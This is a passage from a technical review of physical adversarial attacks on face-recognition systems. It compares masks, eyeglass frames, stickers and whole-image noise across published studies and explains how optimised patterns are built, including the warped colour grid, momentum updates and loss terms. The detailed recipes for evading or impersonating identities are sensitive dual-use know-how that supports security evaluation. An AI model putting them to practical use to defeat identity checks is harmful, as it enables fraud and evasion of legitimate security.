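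The control takes almost no extra work for ROA. The first stage already places a grey rectangle where it raises the loss most, so a tester only has to record whether the system still recognises the person after that stage. The same check would have improved Wu and colleagues' study of the effect of area, which used square patches.

Tests with real objects can also include a control. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) had 30 people walk along a corridor in front of a security camera. When they wore no face mask, the system recognised them in 74.83% of the frames in which it detected a face. The rate fell to 53.04% with a plain blue mask and to 5.72% with a fabric mask that had an adversarial pattern. The blue mask therefore accounts for about a third of the loss seen with the adversarial mask (22 of 69 percentage points). A mask with randomly coloured pixels gave 54.76%,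 so an unoptimised busy pattern was no more harmful than a plain surface.

The effect of a blank object also depends on the stored photographs. In digital tests with ArcFace, Zolfi and colleagues found that a blue mask lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.73 to 0.40 when the stored vectors came only from bare faces. When they added masked versions of the same photographs, the drop was only from 0.68 to 0.55. The corridor test used stored vectors made with face masks. The plain mask would probably have prevented more matches if those vectors had come only from bare faces, since an average of 0.40 is barely above the 0.38 that the system required for a match.

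Researchers should describe exactly what the control looked like. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* describes its blank forehead patch as a grey rectangle in one place and a noise rectangle in another. The difference may matter for FaceNet, which was much more sensitive to that patch than ArcFace.

A random-pattern control needs several patterns, because one may be unrepresentative. Borsukiewicz and colleagues digitally applied 100 random stripe and chevron designs to faces. The accuracy of one FaceNet model fell from 97% without the designs to an average of 84% with them. The most harmful random design reduced it to 27%, and the best patterns optimised on that model reduced it to between 0.1% and 13.5%. If the most harmful random design had been the only control, optimisation would still have shown a gain, but a much smaller one than against the average.

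## Face masks

Recognisers differ greatly in how accurately they identify people wearing ordinary masks, so the share of an adversarial mask's effect that comes from covering the face depends on the recogniser.

### Recognition of people in ordinary masks

The largest public tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, ran 152 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs. They used software to draw masks on pictures of travellers at the US border, then compared the results with bare-faced photographs from the same people's immigration applications. At the thresholds used, the algorithms wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of strangers. The most accurate algorithms missed about 0.3% of genuine matches without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which hid about 70% of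 the face. Other algorithms that did well on bare faces missed 10% to 40% with masks.

Slides from NIST (2020) compare two algorithms that predate the pandemic. Adding the same light-blue mask raised the share of matches missed from 0.4% to 2.4% for one algorithm and from 1% to 43% for the other. A mask attack tested on the second algorithm could therefore seem effective even if the mask had no pattern.

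Error rates have fallen considerably since then. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a vendor's page about NIST's continuing test, lists the best results as of December 2023. The leading algorithm missed 0.60% of matches with masks and 0.13% without, at a threshold that falsely matched one in a million pairs of different people. Most attack studies use public models not designed for masked faces, so the plain masks in these studies probably cause more errors than they would with a current commercial product.

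Ngan and colleagues found that most algorithms falsely matched different people slightly less often when only the new photograph showed a mask than when neither photograph did. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms made these errors 10 to 100 times as often as they did without masks. A plain mask therefore makes dodging easier and impersonation slightly harder, unless the gallery also contains masked faces.

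Many algorithms also made more errors with black and red masks than with white and light-blue ones, though Ngan and colleagues did not establish why. A control mask should therefore resemble the adversarial mask in colour as well as shape. Each of NIST's masks was a single colour, so these tests do not measure the effect of a pattern.

### The colour grid in *FACESEC*

Cloth and non-woven fabric cannot hold pixel-level detail, so a pattern that depended on it would be lost in printing. The coarse grid that Tong and colleagues use instead in *FACESEC* works as follows:

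1. It starts with a matrix of 8 × 16 colours, all set to zero.
2. It enlarges the matrix to a rectangle of 80 × 160 pixels and places this in an empty image the size of the photograph.
3. It cuts the rectangle down the middle into two halves of 80 × 80 pixels.
4. It warps each half so that its four corners land where that half of a mask would sit on the face.
5. It adds the result to the photograph, calculates the gradient of the loss for each colour in the matrix, changes the colours and returns to step 2.

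Two halves can slope away from the nose in different directions, which one flat rectangle could not do. The warp in step 4 is a perspective transformation, the kind that turns a square floor tile into a trapezium in a photograph. For each pixel (*x*, *y*) of the warped half, a 3 × 3 matrix *N* gives the point (*u*, *v*) of the flat half that supplies its colour:

*u* = (*N*₁₁*x* + *N*₁₂*y* + *N*₁₃) / (*N*₃₁*x* + *N*₃₂*y* + *N*₃₃)

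*v* = (*N*₂₁*x* + *N*₂₂*y* + *N*₂₃) / (*N*₃₁*x* + *N*₃₂*y* + *N*₃₃)

If the rows of *N* are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.005, 0, 1), the denominator for the pixel at *x* = 40 and *y* = 66 is 0.005 × 40 + 1 = 1.2. This makes *u* 40 / 1.2 ≈ 33.3 and *v* 66 / 1.2 = 55. With cells 10 pixels wide, the colour comes from the fourth column and sixth row of the grid.

The gradient for a cell is in effect the sum of the gradients of all the pixels that show it. If four pixels in a cell have gradients of 5, −1, −1 and −2, the sum is 1, so the attack brightens the whole cell, even though darkening any of the last three pixels would raise the loss. A pixel-level attack could brighten the first pixel and darken the other three.

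To apply momentum, as the appendix to *FACESEC* sets out, the program keeps a running direction *g*, adds the new gradient divided by the size of the loss, and moves each colour value by a fixed step *α*:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = *μ* · *g*ₜ + ∇*L* / |*L*|

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *α* · sign(*g*ₜ₊₁)

The momentum parameter *μ* sets how much of the old direction is kept. With *μ* = 0.5, an old direction of 4 and a new scaled gradient of −1 give 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, so the value keeps rising even though the new gradient is negative.

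Momentum helps the grid work better against unknown models. When the attacker knew a closed-set system's training photographs but not its architecture, grids computed on the best single substitute model dodged recognition in 18–28% of attempts without momentum and 26–38% with it. Using momentum with four substitute models at once raised the range to 32–42%.

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, dodging with the grid succeeded in at least 99% of attempts on each of the five closed-set systems. One grid shared by 20 photographs still worked on 56% to 91% of them in closed-set systems and 92% to 100% in open-set systems. Impersonation depended far more on knowing the model. On open-set systems, it succeeded in 87% to 99% of attempts with full knowledge but in at most 5% when the attacker had computed the grid on a different model. Tong and colleagues report no results for a plain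 mask, so it is unclear how many of the successful dodges needed the colours.

### One printed pattern for everyone

The Adversarial Mask of Zolfi and colleagues is a single pattern meant to hide anyone who wears it from face recognition. It has 60 × 112 freely chosen pixels instead of a grid. The program penalises total variation to keep the pattern printable on fabric, which removes most of the fine detail, as a grid would.

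The program has to fit this flat pattern to faces of different shapes and orientations. It finds landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, reconstructs the face in three dimensions, and unwraps it into a flat map in which each position corresponds to the same point on every face. It places the mask on this map with small random changes in position, angle, contrast and brightness, then wraps the face and mask back into an ordinary picture. Every stage is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each mask pixel affects the recogniser's output.

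Zolfi and colleagues fitted the pattern to 500 photographs of 100 people by minimising

average of (cos + 1)/2 + 0.1 · TV

where cos is the similarity between the masked face and the same person's stored vector, and TV is total variation scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pattern with an average similarity of 0.10 and a TV of 0.2 scores 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57. A busier one with a similarity of 0.06 and a TV of 0.6 scores 0.53 + 0.06 = 0.59, so the program prefers the first even though it is slightly weaker.

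The mask was designed for a 100-layer ArcFace model. On photographs of 200 other people, it lowered that model's average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1, and masks fitted to each wearer lowered it by only about 0.1 more. The same pattern gave averages of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.28 on ArcFace models with 50, 34 and 18 layers. A pattern computed on MagFace, a model trained with a different loss, transferred less well, with averages of 0.07 on MagFace and 0.26 on ArcFace.

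The optimised patterns resemble the lower half of a man's face, even when optimised using only photographs of women. Zolfi and colleagues therefore used printed lower faces as additional controls in their corridor trial. Fifteen men and fifteen women each walked past the camera seven times. The system used the 100-layer ArcFace model, with a threshold that accepted 1% of comparisons between different people.

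| What the participant wore | Frames in which the system recognised them |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Random colours | 54.76% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.04% |
| Printed lower face of a man | 30.85% |
| Printed lower face of a woman | 28.36% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.61% |

Covering the lower face accounts for a third of the loss. Printing someone else's features on the mask adds 22 to 25 percentage points, and optimising the pattern adds another 23 to 25. Comparing the optimised pattern only with the blue mask would make the effect of optimisation look twice as large. The man's face was no more effective than the woman's, so the masculine look of the optimised patterns probably doesn't explain why they work.

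Zolfi and colleagues also digitally drew a blue mask over the adversarial one in the recorded frames. Recognition rose from 5.72% to 57.3%, close to the rate for a real blue mask. The difference between the two masks was therefore due to the pattern, not to how people walked or held their heads.

The system reported a person as identified only after recognising them in 7 of 10 consecutive frames. By this rule, it identified one of the 30 people in the adversarial fabric mask and at least 25 of 30 in every control condition, including the printed faces. A printed face prevented recognition in about 70% of frames, but since most people wearing one were still identified, the recognised frames must have come in runs, perhaps when the person was close to the camera.

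### Realistic masks for impersonation

*Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents SASMask, a method that aims to produce a mask that looks like ordinary fashion but makes the wearer match a chosen person. It starts with a network that redraws a mask design in the style of a given picture. Further training adjusts the network until its designs also fool the recogniser. Four penalties keep each design smooth and close to its harmless version, the original motif and the style.

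Some styles suit a target better than others, so the program chooses the style during training. It cannot calculate a gradient for an all-or-nothing choice. Instead it blends the styles, giving style *i* the share

exp(*w*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*w*ⱼ/*τ*), summed over all styles *j*

and adjusts the weights *w* along with the network. With two styles weighted 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are 55% and 45% at *τ* = 1, but 88% and 12% at *τ* = 0.1, the value in the paper. The blend is then close to a single style, and the finished mask uses only the style with the largest weight.

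Gong and colleagues had full knowledge of an ArcFace model, and they trained on 400 photographs and tested on 1,000 others. They also filled the same mask region in other ways. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model accepted the face as the target.

| Face or filling of the mask region | 3 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Mask without an attack | 6.3% | 3.5% |
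| Random perturbation | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Optimised round patch, radius 28 pixels | 8.1% | 4.6% |
| PGD, changes of up to half the colour range | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| Adversarial Mask method | 88.4% | 69.8% |
| SASMask | 90.6% | 89.8% |

Hiding the lower face contributes nothing to these successes, because it moves a face away from its own stored vector but there is no reason to expect it to move the face towards a particular stranger's. Nearly all of SASMask's effect therefore comes from the pattern.

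The absolute rates are inflated, however, because with 50 targets the model accepted even bare-faced strangers in 6.1% of comparisons, about 60 times the rate in *FACESEC*. The rates in the PGD row are also surprisingly low, given that the *FACESEC* grid reached 87% or more with full knowledge and far fewer adjustable values. PGD ran for only 40 steps, so the table probably understates how effective unrestricted pixel changes can be.

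Making the masks realistic lowered the attack's success only slightly in these tests. For one target, removing all four penalties raised success from 98.8% to 99.7%, while measured similarity to the harmless mask fell from 0.91 to 0.63 (1 means identical). This measure does not show whether a bystander would find the mask ordinary. Wei and colleagues make the same complaint about inconspicuous attacks in general, whose designers mostly argue that they are inconspicuous instead of measuring it.

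SASMask also transferred well. Masks computed on one network architecture fooled four others in 43% to 88% of attempts on average, compared with at most 5% for the *FACESEC* grid. Shared training data cannot be the main reason for this difference. All of Gong and colleagues' models were trained on the same photographs, but the ArcFace models in *FACESEC* also shared their training data. It may matter more that Gong and colleagues fitted each pattern to hundreds of faces instead of one, that their mask filled more than half of a tightly cropped image, and that the single target they used for this test was the easiest of the four they had tried individually.

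Ten people then wore printed masks in front of a camera. The recogniser misidentified them as the target in 1% of photographs without a mask, 3% with a surgical mask, 7.25% with fashionable masks, 76.75% with the Adversarial Mask method and 85.25% with SASMask. The gap between ordinary and adversarial masks is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between the two adversarial methods could be, because the 400 photographs for each method contain only 40 combinations of wearer and mask.

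On three commercial services, digital SASMask images raised the similarity score from 9 to 34 (Baidu), from 49 to 86 (iFLYTEK) and from 11 to 38 (Tencent). The Adversarial Mask method did about as well. Gong and colleagues give no acceptance thresholds for these services, so the scores do not show how many attempts would have succeeded.

The newest mask attack appears to be NatMask, which VIPL (2025), a computer vision group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presents as a way to protect privacy. It fits the mask through 3D reconstruction and adds identity features to the mask's style so that the attack transfers better. The wearer prints the design on A4 paper and attaches it to a regular mask. VIPL reports that NatMask was much more effective than regular masks at dodging and impersonation in tests on four public models and three commercial services, and that people judged it more natural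 than competing designs. The announcement gives no success rates, so NatMask cannot be ranked against the older masks.

### Area, position or coarse pattern

Tong and colleagues found the grid more effective than their other wearable perturbations against unknown models. Its larger area, its position or its coarser pattern could explain this.

The open-set results in the appendix to *FACESEC* give some support to the idea that face mask grids work partly because of the area they cover. Tong and colleagues computed grids on each of six models and tried them on the other five. Average dodging success ranged from 29% to 69% across target models, but only from 53% to 60% across the models used to compute the grids. The choice of model for computing the grid therefore hardly mattered, as one would expect if much of the effect came from covering the face. Transferred impersonation almost always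 failed, which also fits this explanation, since covering a face can hide a person but cannot supply another identity. This evidence is weak, though, because eyeglass and sticker patterns also failed at transferred impersonation, and some models may be fragile under any attack.

A large area alone does not make a patch effective. When Gong and colleagues increased the radius of their round patches from 20 to 28 pixels, the area nearly doubled, from about 10% to 20% of the image, but the impersonation success rate with 50 targets rose only from 4.2% to 4.6%. Either impersonation benefits less from area than dodging does, or the method used for the patches was too weak to use the extra area.

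The lower face does not seem to be an especially effective place to disrupt recognition. Ngan and colleagues drew masks up to three heights. The median newer algorithm's error rate was 6 times its bare-faced rate when the mask left the nose uncovered, 20 times with a normal fit and 30 times when the mask reached nearly to the eyes. Extending a mask sideways across the cheeks raised errors by a factor of only about 1.5. Covering the nose therefore seems to matter more than covering the cheeks, but the added areas differed in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

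The best evidence for using a simple pattern comes from the forehead patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. Allowing colour lowered the patch's success by 28 percentage points on FaceNet, which the program could not query, and by 11 points on ArcFace, which it could. This result fits the idea that simpler patterns transfer better, but it concerns colour rather than resolution. Nobody appears to have compared a grid with a pixel-level pattern in the same mask region.

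A digital experiment could separate the three explanations. An evaluator would fill the *FACESEC* mask region in turn with a plain colour, a stranger's lower face, the grid and a pixel-level pattern, and test each on models not used to compute the patterns. The evaluator would then repeat the test with a region of equal area over the eyes and forehead.

If area is the main cause, the plain mask should prevent recognition nearly as often as the grid. If coarseness helps, the grid should do so more often than the pixel-level pattern. If position matters, moving the region should change the results for all four fillings. About 400 photographs per condition, four times as many as Tong and colleagues used, would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

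## All types tested on the same undefended systems

Most of the experiments described so far tested one or two perturbation types, and each used its own models, photographs and thresholds. *FACESEC* tested whole-image noise, eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks on the same five recognisers and the same photographs, so its results are the best available basis for comparing types. However, the types also differ in area, position and resolution, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one property.

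### Models, photographs and attack settings

The five recognisers are VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models with 18, 50 and 101 layers. For the open-set tests, Tong and colleagues used the published models unchanged. They took one frontal photograph of each of 100 people from LFW and used a second photograph of each person as the gallery image.

For the closed-set tests, the researchers trained each model further on 100 people from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. Each person had 150 photographs for training, 30 for validation and one for testing. Every success rate in either setting therefore comes from 100 photographs, so a single success changes it by one percentage point.

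The three local attacks ran for 200 steps and whole-image noise for 40, with the usual limits on colour changes. Recognition errors on unaltered photographs count as successful dodges. There cannot have been many of these errors in the closed-set systems, because the weakest attack on each system succeeded in at most 5% of attempts and an attack is unlikely to make a face easier to recognise.

### Closed-set dodging at each level of knowledge

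The table shows dodging on the closed-set systems at the four levels of knowledge. Each cell gives the average over the five systems, followed by the lowest and highest rates.

| Perturbation | Attacker knows neither | Training photographs | Architecture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | 76% (40–87%) | 79% (51–92%) | 91% (81–100%) | 98% (94–100%) |
| Eyeglass frame | 11% (3–23%) | 13% (3–28%) | 55% (26–90%) | 99% (98–100%) |
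| Stickers | 2% (0–5%) | 3% (1–6%) | 40% (8–92%) | 97% (94–100%) |
| Face mask | 28% (26–30%) | 36% (32–42%) | 68% (54–83%) | 100% (99–100%) |

When the attacker has full knowledge of the system, every type succeeds in at least 94% of attempts, so the types can hardly differ. The remaining gaps are hardly larger than the variation between runs. *FACESEC* lists the same full-knowledge sticker attack in two tables, with success rates of 94% and 91% on ArcFace50 and 95% and 93% on ArcFace101. Liu and colleagues found similarly high success rates on MobileFaceNet.

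The types separate once the attacker has to work from substitute models. These are the rates for an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the training photographs:

| Closed-set target | Whole-image noise | Eyeglass frame | Stickers | Face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 40% | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| FaceNet | 83% | 13% | 1% | 30% |
| ArcFace18 | 87% | 6% | 1% | 27% |
| ArcFace50 | 87% | 9% | 0% | 29% |
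| ArcFace101 | 81% | 3% | 4% | 26% |

Face masks succeeded more often than stickers by 21 to 29 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Their lead over eyeglass frames was also too large to be chance on four systems (17 to 23 points), but the 3-point lead on VGGFace could be chance. Frames clearly did better than stickers on VGGFace, FaceNet and ArcFace50. On the other two systems, the counts were 6 successes against 1 and 3 against 4, which do not show which type did better.

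Even this attacker knew which people the system could identify, because Tong and colleagues trained the substitute models on other VGGFace2 photographs of the same 100 people.

The mask's success rates are very similar across the five networks, although the networks differ a great deal. This may be because the mask works mostly by hiding the face. When Liu and colleagues simply covered the mask region, the accuracy of their own 100-person classifier fell by 27 percentage points, about the same as the mask's success rate here. The match may be a coincidence, because covering the glasses region lowered accuracy by 25 points, which is higher than the optimised frames' success rate on any system in the table.

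Whole-image noise transferred best, partly because it gained most from the methods Tong and colleagues used to improve transfer. On ArcFace50, when the attacker knew the training photographs, noise computed on the best single substitute model without momentum dodged recognition in 35% of attempts. Using four substitutes and momentum raised this to 90%. The same methods added at most 11 percentage points for eyeglass frames and 4 for stickers on any of the five systems. Better methods for transferring noise may therefore not help with wearable objects.

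### Transfer between open-set systems

For the open-set tests, the appendix to *FACESEC* adds a sixth model, FaceNet+, which has FaceNet's architecture but was trained on VGGFace2 instead of the CASIA-WebFace dataset. Each model served as the substitute for attacks on the other five. The table gives the dodging rates averaged over the five substitutes.

| Open-set target | Whole-image noise | Eyeglass frame | Stickers | Face mask |
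|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 26% | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| FaceNet | 44% | 44% | 12% | 56% |
| FaceNet+ | 23% | 20% | 2% | 29% |
| ArcFace18 | 43% | 17% | 22% | 52% |
| ArcFace50 | 46% | 22% | 24% | 65% |
| ArcFace101 | 41% | 19% | 12% | 63% |
| All six | 37% | 33% | 20% | 56% |

Face masks are the most effective type on average, ahead even of whole-image noise. The exception is VGGFace. With patterns computed on FaceNet, eyeglass frames dodged VGGFace in 79% of attempts and face masks in 67%, but this 12-point gap is about as large as the margin of error for two separate samples of 100. With three of the other four substitutes, the frames led by 4, 4 and 2 points, and with the fourth they trailed by 4. The two types are therefore probably about equally effective against VGGFace, whereas masks lead by 34 to 44 points on average against the ArcFace models.

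Whether stickers or eyeglass frames were more effective depended on the model. Frames were much more effective on VGGFace, FaceNet and FaceNet+, while stickers were slightly more effective on ArcFace18 and ArcFace50. Tests on only one of these models could therefore lead to different conclusions about which object is more dangerous.

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. This holds for the local types even though the closed-set attacks had the advantage of four substitutes at once. Average attack success rises from 2% on closed-set systems to 20% on open-set systems for stickers, from 11% to 33% for frames and from 28% to 56% for masks.

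The decision rule could account for much of this difference. An open-set system rejects a match when the similarity falls below a threshold, while a closed-set system has to choose someone from a list and fails only if somebody else scores higher. Suppose an object lowers the similarity between Anna's photograph and her stored image from 0.7 to 0.25. An open-set system with a threshold of 0.28 rejects the match, but a closed-set system still picks Anna if everyone else on the list scores below 0.25. The two tests also used different photographs, and the closed-set systems had learned each person's face from 150 pictures, whereas the open-set systems had a single gallery image.

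The conclusion does not hold for whole-image noise. Its success rate averaged 76% on closed-set systems and 37% on open-set ones. Most of that drop probably comes from using one substitute instead of four. When the attacker used one substitute with momentum and knew the training photographs, noise dodged the closed-set systems in 43% of attempts, close to the 37% on open-set systems.

### Architecture and training data

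Knowing the architecture helped the attacker much more than knowing the training photographs. On closed-set systems, knowing the architecture raised the average dodging rate by 44 percentage points for eyeglass frames, 37 for stickers, 40 for face masks and 16 for whole-image noise. Knowing the training photographs added 8 points for masks and about 3 or less for the other types. The difference was largest for stickers on FaceNet, where the dodging rate rose from 1% to 92% with the architecture and stayed at 1% with the photographs.

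The 8-point rise for masks may be real, since the rate rose on all five systems, but no single rise is larger than its margin of error. The one reversal was noise on ArcFace50, which succeeded in 90% of attempts when the attacker knew the photographs and 81% when the attacker knew the architecture. An attacker who knows the architecture uses one substitute instead of four, and noise works much better with four.

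The main result may arise because networks with the same architecture learn to respond to similar fine details, which a pixel pattern can exploit. But in the closed-set test, the attacker probably had more than the target's architecture. Tong and colleagues started each closed-set model from the published weights of its open-set counterpart, then trained it on the 100 people. If they prepared the substitutes in the same way, a substitute with the target's architecture was close to a copy of the target.

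FaceNet and FaceNet+ allow a fairer test because they share an architecture but not training data. The next table compares patterns computed on the substitute that shares the target's architecture with those computed on the most successful of the other four substitutes.

| Perturbation | On FaceNet: same architecture | On FaceNet: best other | On FaceNet+: same architecture | On FaceNet+: best other |
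|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | 94% | 55% | 47% | 41% |
| Eyeglass frame | 61% | 54% | 40% | 26% |
| Stickers | 15% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Face mask | 63% | 62% | 40% | 34% |

For stickers and masks, matching the target's architecture gained the attacker at most 6 points, which could be chance. The 14-point gain for frames on FaceNet+ is just outside the margin of error. These gains are so much smaller than the closed-set ones that shared starting weights probably explain most of the closed-set effect. The practical risk remains because an operator may well adapt a public model, and an attacker who guesses which one may need to know little else.

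Shared training data did not help attacks transfer in the open-set tests either. The three ArcFace models were trained on the same collection, but eyeglass frames computed on one of them dodged another in 20% of attempts on average, about as often as frames computed on VGGFace or the two FaceNets did.

Zolfi and colleagues provide some independent support for the role of architecture, because their mask transferred better to ArcFace models closer in depth to the model used to compute it. Yang and colleagues also concluded from *RobFR* that architecture affects a model's robustness more than the training loss does, but that finding does not show what an attacker gains from knowing the target model.

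Although knowing a target's training data was of little use to an attacker, the choice of data made a large difference to how well the target resisted attack. Transferred face masks dodged FaceNet in 56% of attempts and FaceNet+ in only 29%. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested two FaceNets, each trained on one of the same two collections. With random stripes and chevrons drawn on the faces, the one trained on VGGFace2 averaged 90% accuracy and the one trained on CASIA-WebFace 84%. The order reversed when volunteers wore the strongest optimised pattern as paint, with 49% accuracy for the VGGFace2 model and 55% for the CASIA-WebFace model.

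### One pattern for twenty faces

An attack is harder when several photographs must share one pattern, even if the attacker knows the model completely. Sharing also reveals differences between perturbation types that don't show up when each photograph has its own pattern. The table gives the dodging rates when 20 photographs share a pattern.

| System and perturbation | VGGFace | FaceNet | ArcFace18 | ArcFace50 | ArcFace101 |
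|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set, whole-image noise | 15% | 21% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Closed-set, eyeglass frame | 23% | 62% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| Closed-set, stickers | 9% | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Closed-set, face mask | 56% | 91% | 67% | 72% | 67% |
| Open-set, whole-image noise | 53% | 2% | 46% | 47% | 41% |
| Open-set, eyeglass frame | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| Open-set, stickers | 100% | 90% | 99% | 0% (probable error) | 97% |
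| Open-set, face mask | 100% | 98% | 92% | 94% | 100% |

On closed-set systems, the success rate of face masks is 29 to 65 points higher than that of the next best type. The margins of error are wide because each cell has only five patterns. For a success rate of 67%, the 95% margin is about 9 points if the photographs are independent, but about 41 points if all photographs that share a pattern succeed or fail together. The true margin lies between these values. The gaps of about 60 points on the ArcFace models are convincing, but the 29-point gap on FaceNet is less so.

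The gap was smaller when fewer photographs shared a pattern. With five photographs per pattern, frames still succeeded in 71% to 100% of closed-set attempts and masks in 92% to 100%. The success rate for stickers had already fallen to 15% on ArcFace101 and 28% on ArcFace50.

Some of the published results look wrong. The 0% for stickers on the open-set ArcFace50 is almost certainly an error, because patterns shared by ten photographs had worked on all 100, and even stickers computed on other models dodged ArcFace50 in 21% to 27% of attempts. The 2% for noise on the open-set FaceNet is also hard to believe, since noise made for VGGFace dodged FaceNet in 55% of attempts. The closed-set mask rates for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical at all four batch sizes (99%, 92%, 90% and 67%), so someone may have copied one row into the other.

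Excluding the 0% result, stickers worked about as well as masks on open-set systems, and their success rate was 32 percentage points higher than that of eyeglass frames on both ArcFace18 and ArcFace101. On the closed-set versions of those models, stickers shared by 20 photographs never succeeded. Stickers cover about three times as much of the image as frames, which may be enough to push a similarity score below a threshold without making another person the best match.

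The method of computing shared patterns puts whole-image noise at a disadvantage. Each step raises the loss on only one photograph, the one with the lowest loss at that point. With 20 photographs, the 200 steps for a local pattern average ten per photograph. Whole-image noise gets only 40 steps, an average of two per photograph, and might have done better with more.

Optimizing for the hardest photograph can also lower the success rate. If no perturbation works on one face in the batch, the program may spend most of its steps on that face and too few on others that needed only a small change. An attacker who cared about the average could optimize for it instead.

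*FACESEC* tests each shared pattern on the photographs used to compute it, so the rates do not show how well a pattern would work on new people. Zolfi and colleagues' mask also worked on new people, so it is better evidence that one mask pattern can work for many wearers.

### Impersonation

Local perturbations that transferred well enough to keep a system from recognizing a person almost never made it accept that person as someone else. For closed-set systems, the impersonation target was always the next person on the list. The table shows impersonation rates averaged over all systems of each kind.

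| Perturbation | Closed-set, full knowledge | Closed-set, architecture known | Closed-set, neither known | Open-set, full knowledge | Open-set, computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | 97% | 58% | 16% | 100% | 30% |
| Eyeglass frame | 82% | 8% | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| Stickers | 80% | 4% | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Face mask | 82% | 7% | 1% | 93% | 1% |

When the attacker has full knowledge of the system, the three local types have nearly the same average closed-set success rate, but their order depends on the model. Stickers succeeded in 94% of attempts on ArcFace18 and masks in 77%, while on ArcFace101 masks succeeded in 73% and stickers in 50%. Both gaps exceed sampling error, so neither object is better for impersonation in general.

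When the attacker lacks full knowledge of the system, the local types mostly differ too little to rank. The best transfer between open-set models was 12%, for frames computed on ArcFace50 and tested on ArcFace18. Knowing the architecture helped noticeably only on the closed-set FaceNet, where the local types reached 21% to 28%. On the other four systems they reached at most 5%.

Whole-image noise transferred to other models far better than these local patterns did, perhaps because it can affect every facial feature that another model might use. A test that included only noise would therefore greatly overstate how easily an attacker could use the local patterns to impersonate someone on an unknown model.

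### Later tests and newer recognisers

Later digital tests confirm that full knowledge almost guarantees a successful dodge, but they change the order of the types in transfer attacks. Xiao and colleagues computed their face-like patches for a face mask as well as for the eye region. The table gives the dodging rates on models other than the one used to compute the patches:

| Computed on | Tested on | Eye region | Face mask |
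|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | CosFace | 49% | 30% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 87% | 73% |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 37% | 40% |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 93% | 74% |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 20% | 14% |
| FaceNet | CosFace | 25% | 14% |

The eye region did better in five of the six cases, and the exception is within sampling error. When the program optimised each pixel separately, the averages were 21% for the eye region and 7% for the mask. *FACESEC* found the opposite order, with masks ahead of frames. But the objects differ, because the eye patch probably covers the eyes themselves, unlike a thin frame, and the mask had no coarse colour grid. The poor transfer of thin frames is therefore not evidence that the eye region is a bad place for a perturbation.

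Impersonation also transferred much more often in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Masks with face-like patterns, computed on ArcFace, let the attacker pass as the target in 47% of attempts on CosFace and 28% on FaceNet. They set each threshold for the best overall accuracy rather than for a false acceptance rate of 0.001, which probably made impersonation easier.

In another of their tests, an attack succeeded if the model picked the target as the closest of 400 people, so no threshold was needed. Masks with face-like patterns, computed on ArcFace, succeeded in 20% of attempts on CosFace and 13% on FaceNet. Masks with separately optimised pixels succeeded in 9% and 3%, or 15% and 6% if the search started from the target's own face. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the type of pattern, and the low impersonation rates in *FACESEC* are not an upper limit for local perturbations. The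 realistic masks of Gong and colleagues, which often worked on unknown architectures, also support this conclusion.

How well stickers transfer also depends on how the attacker computes them. In *FACESEC*, stickers made for the ArcFace models dodged the open-set FaceNet in 10% to 12% of attempts. The grey forehead patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, tuned only on ArcFace, did so in 86%. Part of that gap may come from a more fragile target or a different threshold, but a blank rectangle succeeded in only 16% of attempts there, so forehead patches can transfer much better than the *FACESEC* stickers did.

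All five *FACESEC* recognisers are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Some newer recognisers are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. Borsukiewicz and colleagues included three transformers in their face-paint study. On computer-generated images of the strongest pattern, the transformers were 44% to 50% accurate, compared with 4% to 37% for the convolutional models. On painted volunteers, the transformers scored 91% to 94%, but two convolutional ArcFace-style networks scored 95% and 97%, so the advantage of transformers outside simulation is uncertain.

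Face paint covers much more of the face than a frame or a sticker, so these figures do not show whether the local types would rank differently on transformers. Liu and colleagues attacked a transformer with glasses, stickers and face masks, but reported results only with defences in place. Nobody appears to have repeated the full *FACESEC* comparison on undefended transformers.

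## How pose, light and camera change the ranking

*FACESEC* tested attacks on frontal photographs without varying the angle or light. In front of a real camera, people turn their heads, which slants the pattern and hides part of it, and shadows alter its colours. These changes make impersonation harder with every object researchers have tested, but they affect the ranking of the objects less than the choice of target model and the method used to compute the pattern do.

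### A simulated head that can turn

Tests with a few volunteers are hard to repeat because printers, rooms and faces differ from study to study. Yang and colleagues therefore built a simulator for their 2022 paper. It works in four stages:

1. A generator produces a 3D head from one photograph, as a surface and a flat picture of the skin (the texture) that wraps around it. The program adjusts the generator's input until the head matches the photograph, both in its pixels and in its feature vector.
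2. The program puts the pattern into the texture and leaves the surface unchanged.
3. A renderer draws the head from a chosen angle and in a chosen light.
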